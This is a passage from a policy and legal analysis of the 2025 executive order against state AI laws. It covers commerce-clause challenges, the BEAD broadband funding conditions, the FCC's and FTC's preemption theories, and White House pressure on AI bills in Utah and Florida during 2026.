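| Justices | Had the farmers alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Could a court weigh it against the law's benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in some cases |
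| Barrett | Yes | No, not for this law |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

The administration's best case starts from this split. Four justices would have let a challenge over costs go forward even though the law treated everyone equally, so a challenger needs one more vote. Justice Barrett agreed that the burden was substantial, but she saw no way for a court to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. She might find it easier to weigh an AI law whose main benefit is financial, such as preventing fraud. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan might accept better evidence of a burden. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that pork producers could keep their California pigs separate, but a developer with a single model may not have that option.

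The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument in September 2025. It said the burden on commerce from proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, was excessive because the substantial safety benefits promised were unlikely to follow.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) notes that the justices did not say what happens when states impose conflicting requirements, which leaves another opening. Suppose one state required chatbot companies to collect identity documents from every user in the country, and another state forbade it. Some scholars think courts have judged such conflicts by a different test from the one they apply to the burden of a single state's law. That would turn the complaint about a patchwork into a legal argument, but it would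 probably require a real contradiction. If two states want similar safety reports on different forms, a company can send both, even if doing so is a nuisance.

Critics reply that judges should not second-guess a legislature about whether a safety law will make people safer. Bullock notes that the Court in *Pike* expressly said it was not dealing with safety legislation, where it had long accepted local rules. Arizona's only interest in that case was to help its own cantaloupe growers. Some of the critics are conservatives. The Daily Signal's *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* says that *Ross* may limit the task force's options because state AI laws apply equally to companies inside and outside the state. Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation* that the doctrine probably does not stop states from enforcing these laws.

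The Congressional Research Service goes further and concludes that after *Ross* a challenger must allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens. That may be too strict, since six justices said that courts can sometimes weigh the burdens of evenhanded laws. But even the four dissenters on this point only wanted the lower court to do the weighing, and did not say California should lose. The majority urged "extreme caution" about striking down state laws on this ground, and a trial judge would probably take that seriously.

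The critics seem mostly right about the best-known state AI laws. To win on costs alone, the task force would need good figures for what a particular law costs the industry, and companies had produced few in the fight over the moratorium. The First Amendment may be a better ground for challenging some disclosure laws, and that challenge would not depend on *Ross*.

### Withholding broadband money

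Bullock considers the funding provisions the part of the order most likely to affect state lawmaking. A legislature can decide that a bill isn't worth the risk to a grant long before any court rules on whether the threat is legal.

BEAD has money left over because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, changed its rules in June 2025. NTIA dropped the preference for fiber-optic cable and several other requirements, and states had to hold a new round of bidding, which NTIA called the "Benefit of the Bargain". More than $21 billion of the $42.45 billion was likely to remain after construction. NTIA also withdrew its approval of everything else the states had planned to do with their shares and promised new guidance, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025)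 explains.

Congress set the terms of the BEAD program in the U.S. Code section *Grants for broadband deployment*. Each state gets at least $100 million, and a formula divides most of the rest according to how many homes and businesses in each state lack adequate internet service. NTIA must approve each state's plan, and it considers whether the statute allows the proposed use of the money, whether that use is in the public interest, and whether it serves the law's purposes. If NTIA approves the final plan, it "shall" make the remainder of the state's allocation available. Besides construction, states may spend the money on connecting schools and libraries, Wi-Fi in apartment buildings, affordable devices, and any other use that NTIA finds necessary to the program's goals.

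Under the statute, NTIA may also take money back for breaking the rules on distributing it, poor performance, or wasteful or fraudulent spending, and it keeps any other authority it has under existing law. If a state fails to use its full share by the deadline, NTIA must divide the unused part among other states with approved plans. Money that California lost over an AI law might well go to another state, such as Texas.

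None of this mentions AI. The administration can still make a reasonable case using the provisions the order points to, on approving plans and on permitted uses. NTIA has to judge the public interest, and it has broad power to issue guidance. Because it had already withdrawn approval of the non-deployment uses, it would be declining to approve new ones rather than taking back money for approved projects. The order connects AI to broadband by saying that fragmented AI rules threaten applications that need fast networks. INCOMPAS, a trade association of telecom and technology companies, praised this as a "strategic alignment" of broadband and AI policy.

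The wording of the approval test is a problem for this argument, because NTIA must decide whether "the use of funds" is in the public interest, and a state's chatbot rules don't make Wi-Fi for an apartment building any less useful. Bullock finds the claimed link to broadband hard to take seriously because he can't think of a realistic case in which a transparency rule for AI companies would affect an internet provider's ability to build a network. States could also argue that once NTIA approved their final plans, it owed them the rest of their allocations.

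The Rhode Island ruling on transportation grants also helps the states, though a higher court could still reverse it. The judge ruled that the grant statutes did not authorize the immigration conditions, that the department had acted arbitrarily in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, and that it had violated the Constitution's limits on conditions attached to federal spending.

States that sue over BEAD could not argue that NTIA acted arbitrarily, because Congress exempted the agency's decisions on the program from the Administrative Procedure Act. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review those decisions, and it must uphold them unless it finds corruption, fraud, bias or misconduct. States would answer that this lenient standard does not cover claims that NTIA exceeded its powers, but courts rarely accept such arguments.

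The states therefore have the better argument about what Congress authorized, while the procedural rules favor the administration. Bullock writes that "no one knows for sure" whether the conditions are legal. Even a state that wins could go without the money during several years in court. Bullock quotes two commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD funds, while California and New York can afford to go without. If they are right, the order puts the most pressure on states governed by Trump's own party.

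For other discretionary grants, the answer depends on the statute. Some statutes give an agency enough freedom that it may be able to refuse a state for almost any reason, and a few may have a real connection to technology policy. Congress did not have a condition about AI in mind when it wrote most of them.

### Colorado's BEAD money

Colorado, the only state that the order criticizes by name, is an example. According to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Colorado Overview* (2026), the state's allocation was $826.5 million as of December 1, 2025, ten days before Trump signed the order. Its plan to connect 96,065 homes and businesses would cost $420.6 million, leaving $405.9 million.

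If Commerce listed Colorado's act as onerous, the state would become ineligible for the $405.9 million, or 49% of its allocation. It would keep the $420.6 million for construction, because section 5(a) covers only non-deployment funds. The construction money became more secure in January 2026. Colorado's plan received its last federal approval that month, and the state could then sign contracts with internet providers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Colorado, Wyoming Clear NIST Approval on BEAD Plans* (2026).

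Colorado wanted the remaining BEAD funds as well. Its members of Congress wrote in the *Colorado Delegation BEAD Funds Letter* (2025) that the state's broadband office was ready to use them. Any discretionary grants that agencies withheld under section 5(b) would add to the loss.

But $405.9 million is the most Colorado could lose under section 5(a), and the cost of being on the list is probably lower, because states with no disputed AI law didn't know whether they could keep their leftover money either. In September 2026 NTIA set some of it aside for more homes and businesses without service and said that guidance on other uses would come later (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Senators of both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). An AI bill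 can cost a state only the BEAD money it would have received without the bill, and for months nobody could say how much that was.

### First reactions from the states and Congress

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told a roundtable on the Monday after the signing that he was not concerned, because the order "doesn't apply against the states directly". According to Axios, he did not expect Florida to pass anything that would give the Justice Department a commerce clause case, and he was confident the state would win if the department sued anyway. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had been more sympathetic to the federal government's aims. He had signed the 2024 act but disliked it so much that he was willing to support broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

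Doris Matsui, the California Democrat who had opposed the draft in November, called the order "illegal federal coercion, plain and simple" and said it held broadband money hostage. Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, proposed a bill on the same money, the SUCCESS for BEAD Act. It would require NTIA to give states their full funding, and states would then award what was left over through competitive grants. *New BEAD*, a post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, said the bill was widely seen as a way to cancel out the order's BEAD condition. It also reported that 22 states and the District of Columbia asked the FCC in December not to preempt state AI rules. Most were Democratic, but Utah and Tennessee joined them.

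State legislators had mostly made up their minds during the moratorium fight. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina, agreed with the White House that government should not overregulate AI, but he did not believe Washington had the right to "take away my right to protect my constituents". Republican and Democratic lawmakers told Axios they had no plans to stop passing AI laws.

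## Federal agencies carry out the order, January to December 2026

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet a deadline in Trump's order. It created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day early. The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state AI laws, its notice on BEAD money and the FTC's policy statement were all due on March 11. None had appeared by June 22, when Jung reviewed the agencies' progress for WLF. The FTC released a draft nine days later. By early December the tasks stood as follows:

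| Section | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department task force | January 10 | Created January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce list of onerous state laws | March 11 | Apparently unpublished |
| 5(a) | BEAD notice on states with listed laws | March 11 | Apparently unpublished |
| 5(b) | AI conditions on other discretionary grants | None | No known condition |
| 6 | FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due |
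| 7 | FTC policy statement | March 11 | Draft on July 1, no known final version |
| 8 | Recommendation to Congress | None | White House framework on March 20 |

Creating the task force was the easiest of these jobs because the Attorney General did not first have to decide which state laws were unlawful. In April, the task force's lawyers joined a suit that xAI had brought against Colorado's 2024 act. Jung expects the Justice Department to have a harder time in cases it starts itself. One likely reason is that a company can describe how a law affects its product and costs, while the department would have to get that information from companies.

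### The missing Commerce list

Better sources contradict some automated trackers of AI legislation, which recorded the Commerce list as published in March. One is Jung's account. Another is the testimony that Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, gave to a House subcommittee on June 30. When Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's top Democrat, asked about the notice that would tie BEAD money to state AI laws, Roth answered that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that there was "no final decision" on the notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The matter was still open in early September, when Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that NTIA would have to specify in later guidance which states could not get the remaining money because of their AI laws.

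The evidence for the autumn is less direct. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) named the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws: Trump's order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement. A Commerce list would have belonged among them, and Broadband Breakfast follows BEAD closely enough that it would probably have noticed one. So Commerce had very likely published neither document by then.

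Jung thinks the administration changed its strategy in March, when the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws. Commerce also has practical reasons not to publish a list of state laws. Once it names a law, section 5(a) makes that state ineligible for non-deployment funds, which gives the state a specific decision to challenge in court. If Commerce compiled the list honestly, it might have to include Republican states such as Utah and Texas. Without a list, a state has little to sue over, but its legislators can't tell which law, if any, they would have to repeal.

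### Has any state lost money?

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have lost a grant because of an AI law. The administration did hold back BEAD money, but from every state. In March, NTIA and the Commerce Department postponed their guidance on how states could spend the money left over after construction. NTIA held listening sessions in the spring, where people proposed spending the money on digital literacy, devices and cheaper service. At the June hearing, Roth promised guidance "this summer".

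On September 3, NTIA instead announced another round of construction, for homes and businesses that lacked service but had not been eligible for the 2025 bidding. Each state has 30 days to check NTIA's list of locations and another week to post the corrected version. Internet providers, local governments and nonprofits then have 30 days to challenge locations on the list, and the state has 30 days to rule on the challenges. After NTIA sets the state's spending limit, the state has 90 days to hold its bidding, and NTIA then has 90 days to approve the results. A state that used all of this time would finish this process in about June 2027.

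Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that NTIA left every other use of the money to "subsequent guidance". The new round probably puts some money outside the order's scope, because section 5(a) does not cover construction.

Republicans also want the leftover money for their states. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska hopes to use some of it for precision farming, and Representative Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who chairs the subcommittee, hopes to use some to modernize the 911 system. Senators Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana were among those who wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in September, according to Keith. Withholding money only from states on a list might anger fewer Republicans than withholding it from every state, but Commerce would have to publish the list first.

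California has many AI laws, so it is the best test of whether the administration is punishing states over AI. At the June hearing, California and Illinois were the only states still waiting for NTIA to approve their construction plans. Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, said it was "a little hard to believe" that the last two states waiting were among the most Democratic. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application or that she was holding the state to a different standard. NTIA approved both plans in August.

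In early November California accepted $1.4 billion, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. The state objected to some conditions, but these concerned telecommunications. California wants to keep enforcing its net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to offer basic service to everyone in their area, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*.

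NTIA is thus willing to use BEAD to pressure states over their laws, and a state can take the money while disputing the terms. States might not be able to do this with the AI condition. California could accept a grant that came with the telecommunications conditions, but a state on the Commerce list would be ineligible for non-deployment funds from the start.

No agency is known to have refused a state any other discretionary grant because of an AI law, or to have asked a state to sign an agreement not to enforce such a law.

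### The FCC and its power over AI models

The missing list also delays the FCC, whose 90-day period for opening a proceeding on a national disclosure standard cannot start without it. In June, Jung described the agency as "in limbo".

The FCC could act without the list, provided it has the legal power. In September 2025, before Trump signed the order, it asked whether it should preempt state and local AI laws. The question was part of a proceeding on barriers to building wired networks and appeared in a notice of inquiry, a document in which an agency asks questions before proposing any rule. The attorneys general who objected that December argued that no statute gives the FCC this power and that the notice was too vague, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC to Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws*. They asked the agency to abandon any ruling that claimed to preempt such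 laws, PYMNTS reported.

Those attorneys general were defending their own states' powers, but even some supporters of federal preemption agree with them. TechFreedom (2025), the group Jung works for, told the White House in October 2025 that the FCC "lacks the statutory authority" to preempt state AI laws.

The objection looks strong because, as in the 1986 case on depreciation, the FCC has only the powers Congress gave it, and those cover communication by wire and radio. A company that trains an AI model is not providing a communications service, even though people usually reach the model over the internet. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the agency's attempt to bar state net neutrality laws, because the FCC had disclaimed the authority to regulate broadband in that way itself. The FCC has an even weaker claim to authority over AI models than it had over broadband.

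The FCC's best argument is probably that the Communications Act lets it preempt state rules that effectively prevent a company from offering telecommunications service. If a state AI law made it impossible for a phone company to run its network, the FCC might be able to preempt that law. This would not give it power over companion chatbots, hiring software or the safety reports of frontier developers, the subjects of most of the laws in dispute.

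### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC released its draft, the "Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems", on July 1. The commissioners, none of whom were Democrats, voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment until July 31 (FTC, 2026).

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's usual test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to their choice. The FTC argues that AI companies have spent years marketing their products as tools that give the most reliable answer they can, and it quotes their advertising as proof, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). On this theory, users therefore expect accuracy, and a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model away from the accurate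 answer to serve another goal.

The FTC then applies the theory to companies that steer their models because a state law requires it. Its example is Colorado's "recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act", according to a summary that Compliance Alliance reprinted as *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In the FTC's view, obeying the state would not excuse the deception, and a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of Section 5. The agency concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but it considers a state law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

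The agency also says companies can avoid breaking the law by disclosing, repeatedly and conspicuously, that a system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for and expect (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026).

Developers can obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing how they adjust their software, which badly weakens the case for preemption. Suppose a developer adjusts software that ranks job applicants so that it does not unlawfully disadvantage older people. If the FTC is right, this may mislead an employer who expects the unadjusted ranking, but the developer can prevent that by telling the employer about the adjustment. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) makes this point. Moriarty is a privacy lawyer who advised Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under President Biden, so he is not a neutral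 observer, but his argument does not depend on his politics.

Without a direct conflict, the FTC can only argue that state laws like Colorado's obstruct what Congress wanted. Moriarty notes that the Supreme Court has narrowed this type of preemption since the case the FTC cites for it, and that at least one conservative justice wants to abandon it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The argument succeeded in the airbag case, where a federal rule gave carmakers a choice of safety equipment, but no FTC rule gives AI developers a similar choice about bias. Congress wanted Section 5 to protect consumers from deception, and a developer that discloses its adjustments serves that purpose.

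Colorado's law is also a weak example. Governor Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 act on May 14, seven weeks before the FTC's vote. The new law mostly requires notices to people affected by automated decisions, and these notices do not alter a model's output. Moriarty adds that the new law measures bias by existing state and federal civil rights laws. If adjusting a model to satisfy those laws were deceptive, federal civil rights law would create the same problem as Colorado's. In its announcement, the FTC claimed only that Colorado's act "appears to coerce" companies into changing their outputs.

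A more basic difficulty is deciding what an unaltered, truthful output would be. The State Attorneys General (2026) who asked the FTC not to adopt the statement wrote that it wrongly assumes AI outputs are "inherently neutral and reliable". Developers shape a model's answers through the data they train it on and the behavior they reward. The objection is stronger for predictions than for facts. A state could force a company to falsify the date of a battle, because that question has a correct answer. But a prediction of how well an applicant will do in a job is an estimate that may already be biased, and correcting it could make it more accurate. Laws like Colorado's mostly concern such estimates.

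The FTC has little experience to draw on. Nearly all of its examples are hypothetical, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), and the one real case involved a company that exaggerated what its conversational AI tool could do.

### EPIC's reply

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the FTC on July 31 to rescind the policy statement. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that the FTC cannot preempt state law with a policy statement because the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. Congress had considered a moratorium on state AI laws but failed to pass one, and EPIC sees the statement as an attempt to get the same result without a vote.

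EPIC is right about policy statements, but its claim that "the FTC does not have the authority to directly preempt state law" goes too far, at least if it covers regulations as well. The FTC also argues that the FTC Act, which Congress passed in 1914, displaces state laws that conflict with it. Congress can decline to ban a whole category of state laws while leaving an older statute to override one of them, so the failed moratorium doesn't settle whether the FTC is right. The FTC's argument fails mainly because the agency has not identified a real conflict between the Act and a state law.

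EPIC also argues that a company that complies with a state AI law cannot be violating Section 5, and that a company that ignores such a law is more likely to deceive consumers. This is persuasive for the many state laws that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, since telling people this does not deceive them, but it is less persuasive as a general rule. If a state ordered chatbots to give a false answer to a factual question and forbade companies to reveal this, a company could not obey both governments, and federal law would prevail. Moriarty observes that the FTC never claims that any existing state law creates such a conflict.

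The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally skeptical of regulation, suggested that the FTC may only mean that complying with a state AI law is no defense to a federal deception charge. The group told the FTC that this would be useful guidance if the agency explained it properly, but that the established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly" with the FTC Act. This more modest reading is probably the most the FTC can defend, and it would leave every state law in force.

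The statement could still influence companies. EPIC warns that it discourages them from following state laws by threatening federal enforcement. A cautious company would probably keep obeying the state law, because the state can sue it too, and add a disclosure to satisfy the FTC. The FTC's theory would then add the cost of the disclosure to the cost of complying with the state law.

Moriarty thinks the FTC may even have increased the regulation of AI companies. If a company implicitly promises accuracy just by selling a chatbot, it may also implicitly promise to keep users' data secure, or to recommend products without favoring advertisers. A future commission could use the same reasoning to sue companies that break those promises. But an earlier case, *International Harvester*, would help companies fight such suits. In that case, the commission itself refused to treat a company's mere silence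 about a danger as deception, because it feared the concept would then have almost no limits.

The Federal Register entry for the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists no effective date. Four months after the comment period closed, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed and asked whether the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a law.

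## White House pressure and the state sessions of early 2026

Most state legislatures held their 2026 sessions while federal agencies were missing the order's deadlines. At the end of March, Cecilia Kang of the New York Times reported in "States Plow Ahead With A.I. Regulation, Defying Trump" that states had introduced dozens of AI bills since January and already had more than 100 AI laws, on subjects such as children's use of chatbots, security testing and copyright. One Democratic senator in Minnesota had proposed seven AI bills, and a Republican in Utah had proposed safety rules for the largest AI developers. The blogger JL (2026) reposted most of Kang's article as *States Are Embracing AI Regulation, Defying Tech Industry and White House*.

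Kang's figures are rough. Riccardi's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), an Associated Press article, reported more than 1,000 AI proposals in state legislatures in April. Kang's 100 laws must cover many subjects, since only five states passed chatbot laws in 2025. She also wrote that Trump's order "ordered states to stop passing A.I. laws", although it instructs only federal officials. But her main finding holds up. Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026) reached the same conclusion for the Associated Press in June.

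Both reporters found exceptions in Utah and Florida, where Republican legislators let AI bills die after the White House objected. The federal government had not sued either state over AI or taken away any of its grants.

### The Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, the former Google employee who had spoken out against the moratorium in 2025, introduced House Bill 286 in January. He said he had been thinking of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

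The committee's version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), resembled California's SB 53 but added rules on children. It applied mainly to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue that had trained a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Each would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A company whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan.

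The bill would have given companies 15 days to report a safety incident to Utah's AI office. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another safety agency. The state attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

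### The memo

On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with the states, sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026). The office said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", but cited no law and asked for no changes.

Kang wrote that this letter derailed the bill. The order of events is less tidy, because the House had set the bill aside a week earlier, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026):

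| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 27 | A House committee approves the bill 8 to 0 |
| Around February 1 | White House officials begin urging Fiefia to drop it |
| February 5 | The House "circles" the bill, setting it aside without a vote |
| February 12 | The White House sends its memo |
| March 3 | The House returns the bill to its Rules Committee |
| March 6 | The session ends and the bill dies |

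The second date comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the memo. A source told Axios in mid-February that White House officials had spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, and that one had said there was nothing Fiefia could do to make the official happy. The White House may therefore have caused the delay on February 5, but the timing does not prove it. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that Casey Snider, the House majority leader, had made the motion to circle the bill. The memo more likely explains why the House never took the bill up again.

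Michael McKell, the Utah bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's objection to states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

The safety-plan rules do not support that description. They put duties on developers, not on federal agencies, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity. Companies could also have removed details from their published plans to protect national security. Schultz would have had a better case by arguing that the bill applied to how companies develop AI. Fiefia denied that it did, but the bill required reports every three months on the risks of models that a company was using internally, which could include unreleased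 models.

### What Utah passed instead

Utah's legislature continued to regulate AI, passing House Bill 276, which deals with fake intimate images of real people and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) requires a service that generates such images to first get consent from the person shown. Websites must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid complaint, and victims can sue. The law also requires large platforms to preserve data showing where an image or video came from and whether someone has altered it.

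This law requires companies to build particular features into their products, so it is hardly light regulation. The sponsor, Ariel Defay, said she had worked with almost every large technology company operating in Utah and had included protection from lawsuits for companies that take reasonable precautions. The Abundance Institute, a group that favors innovation, still complained that vague wording would drive small firms away, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah targets explicit deepfake images with new takedown law* (2026). Legislators also passed bills on AI in classrooms and deepfake defamation, according to FOX 13's *2026 Utah legislature on energy and technology* (2026).

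Fiefia's other AI bill would have required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and barred the chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. The House passed it 68 to 1, but the Senate rejected it 12 to 15 the day before the session ended, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Neither FOX 13 nor KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes the defeat to the White House. The bill's Senate sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader to whom the White House had addressed its memo.

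That vote makes the memo's effect harder to judge. The Senate would not pass a fairly ordinary chatbot bill that its own majority leader supported, so it might well have rejected HB 286 without pressure from Washington. But the White House prevented the Senate vote that would have settled the question.

### Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have required a parent's consent before a minor could have an account with a companion chatbot, and given that parent some control over the account. All chatbots would have had to tell users they were not human, both at the start of a conversation and every hour after that. The bill would also have restricted the sale of users' personal information and the use of AI copies of people in advertising without their consent, according to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections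 for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Schools could have given children below sixth grade AI teaching tools only in limited cases, such as under staff supervision. State and local governments could not have bought AI from companies tied to hostile foreign governments.

A company that broke the rules would have had 45 days to fix the problem before facing a fine of up to $50,000, though the attorney general could have skipped the waiting period in serious cases.

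The Florida Senate passed the bill on March 4. None of the four House committees assigned the House version held a hearing on it, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). The Senate bill died when the session ended. DeSantis then added AI to a special session he had called for late April to redraw the state's congressional districts. On April 28 the Senate passed the bill again, 37 to 1. It died in a House subcommittee the next day.

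House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican from Miami, said DeSantis was "not wrong" to want to protect children. But Perez told reporters that "this is bigger than just one state" and that Trump's order called for the federal government to handle AI policy, according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). He expected Congress to act soon. Another reason he gave was that no House member had filed a bill on the subject for the special session.

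Perez's statement overstates Trump's order. The order does not bind states, and its instructions on a federal law exempt child safety measures, which made up much of DeSantis's bill. Perez may have been describing the president's wishes rather than the law. Caputo (2026) reported in *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* that the administration had contacted Perez to discourage the bill.

Perez had other reasons to refuse. He and DeSantis had long feuded, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis frustrated after state House speaker denies consideration of AI* (2026), and DeSantis had lost influence since Trump beat him in the 2024 presidential primaries. On the same day, Perez also rejected DeSantis's bill to widen exemptions from school vaccine requirements, which was unrelated to Trump's order. A national technology trade group had opposed the AI bill since January. Sam Garrison, in line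 to be the next speaker, also wanted to leave AI to Washington, so the refusal was not purely personal. Still, the evidence that White House pressure decided the outcome is weaker in Florida than in Utah.

Florida's legislature passed a law requiring companies that build large data centers to pay for their own electricity and water. The White House also wanted companies to cover data centers' energy costs.

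Riccardi reported that AI bills in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri had also stalled because the administration resisted them. He gave no details, so those cases add little evidence.

### Newsom's order

California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to the White House with an executive order of his own on March 30, ten days after the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Kang reported that the order would require AI companies with state contracts to disclose their policies for protecting public safety and explain how they prevent surveillance and the spread of illegal material such as child sexual abuse images. *US States Move Forward With AI Laws*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the order instead as requiring AI tools used by the state to protect privacy, support civil rights and reduce bias.

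The two accounts are compatible, and both describe rules for AI that the state buys or uses. That is a relatively safe subject for a governor, because Trump's order makes an exception for government purchasing and a company that dislikes California's terms can decline the contract. Newsom's order therefore did not test how far a state can go in regulating AI that private customers use. Newsom also promised to defend California's laws regulating such AI, and said Trump was "taking a sledgehammer to the very protections Californians rely on".

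### Pressure without legal force

HB 286 was still a bill, so the White House did not need a legal ground for opposing it. Utah also probably could not have challenged the memo in court, because the memo did not require anyone to do anything. This may be why the administration found it easier to lobby legislators than to publish the Commerce Department's list.

This kind of lobbying works best on the few people who control a legislature's calendar. HB 286 had won every vote on it, and only one of 38 senators had voted against DeSantis's bill in the special session. Neither bill got a vote in the full House, where members would have had to oppose child safety rules in public. Short sessions also help. Utah's ended 22 days after the memo, so its leaders could block the bill just by waiting.

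White House pressure depends on state leaders who want the president's goodwill, and few Democrats do. When a reporter asked about Trump's threats, Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic sponsor of a frontier-model bill in Illinois, answered, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The pressure also doesn't affect laws already in force, and a legislator can reintroduce a failed bill the next year, as Fiefia said he would.

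### The Republican split

White House lobbying had its effect in Republican states, so the argument over it was mostly among Republicans. Kang describes a party that includes wealthy technology executives as well as social conservatives and economic populists who worry about AI's effects. Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator in Ohio, told her that the administration was acting "as if they don't want Big Tech to be inconvenienced". Dozens of Republican state legislators had signed his letter asking the White House to let states regulate AI.

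Fiefia argued from states' rights. He told a group of party activists that defending those rights mattered most when a fellow Republican was president, because doing so then showed principle. He had some support among voters. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, about six in ten Republicans wanted government to do more to regulate AI, compared with nine in ten Democrats.

Some conservatives also doubted the administration's reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that had strongly supported Trump, told NPR that the administration wanted "it both ways." He pointed out that David Sacks had pushed to loosen limits on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China, and he thought those sales were a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

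Other Republicans thought that state regulation would drive the industry away. Dan McCay, a Utah state senator, said HB 286 "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". That seems unlikely for most Utah companies, because nearly all of the bill's duties fell on developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and those developers would have had the same duties wherever they were based. McCay had better grounds for saying that the bill went well beyond child safety.

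Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, sought a middle position between the two camps. In December 2025 he said that government should not tell companies how to develop AI but must step in when companies give children sexualized chatbots (Cabrera, 2025, *‘States must act’*). A week after the memo, he told a conference in Washington that regulation "should be left to the states".

By September 2026 Cox had moved closer to Fiefia on what the rules should require, though he now wanted Congress to set them. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Cox called for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which had been in HB 286. Trump was dismissing concerns about AI as a "HOAX" at the time.

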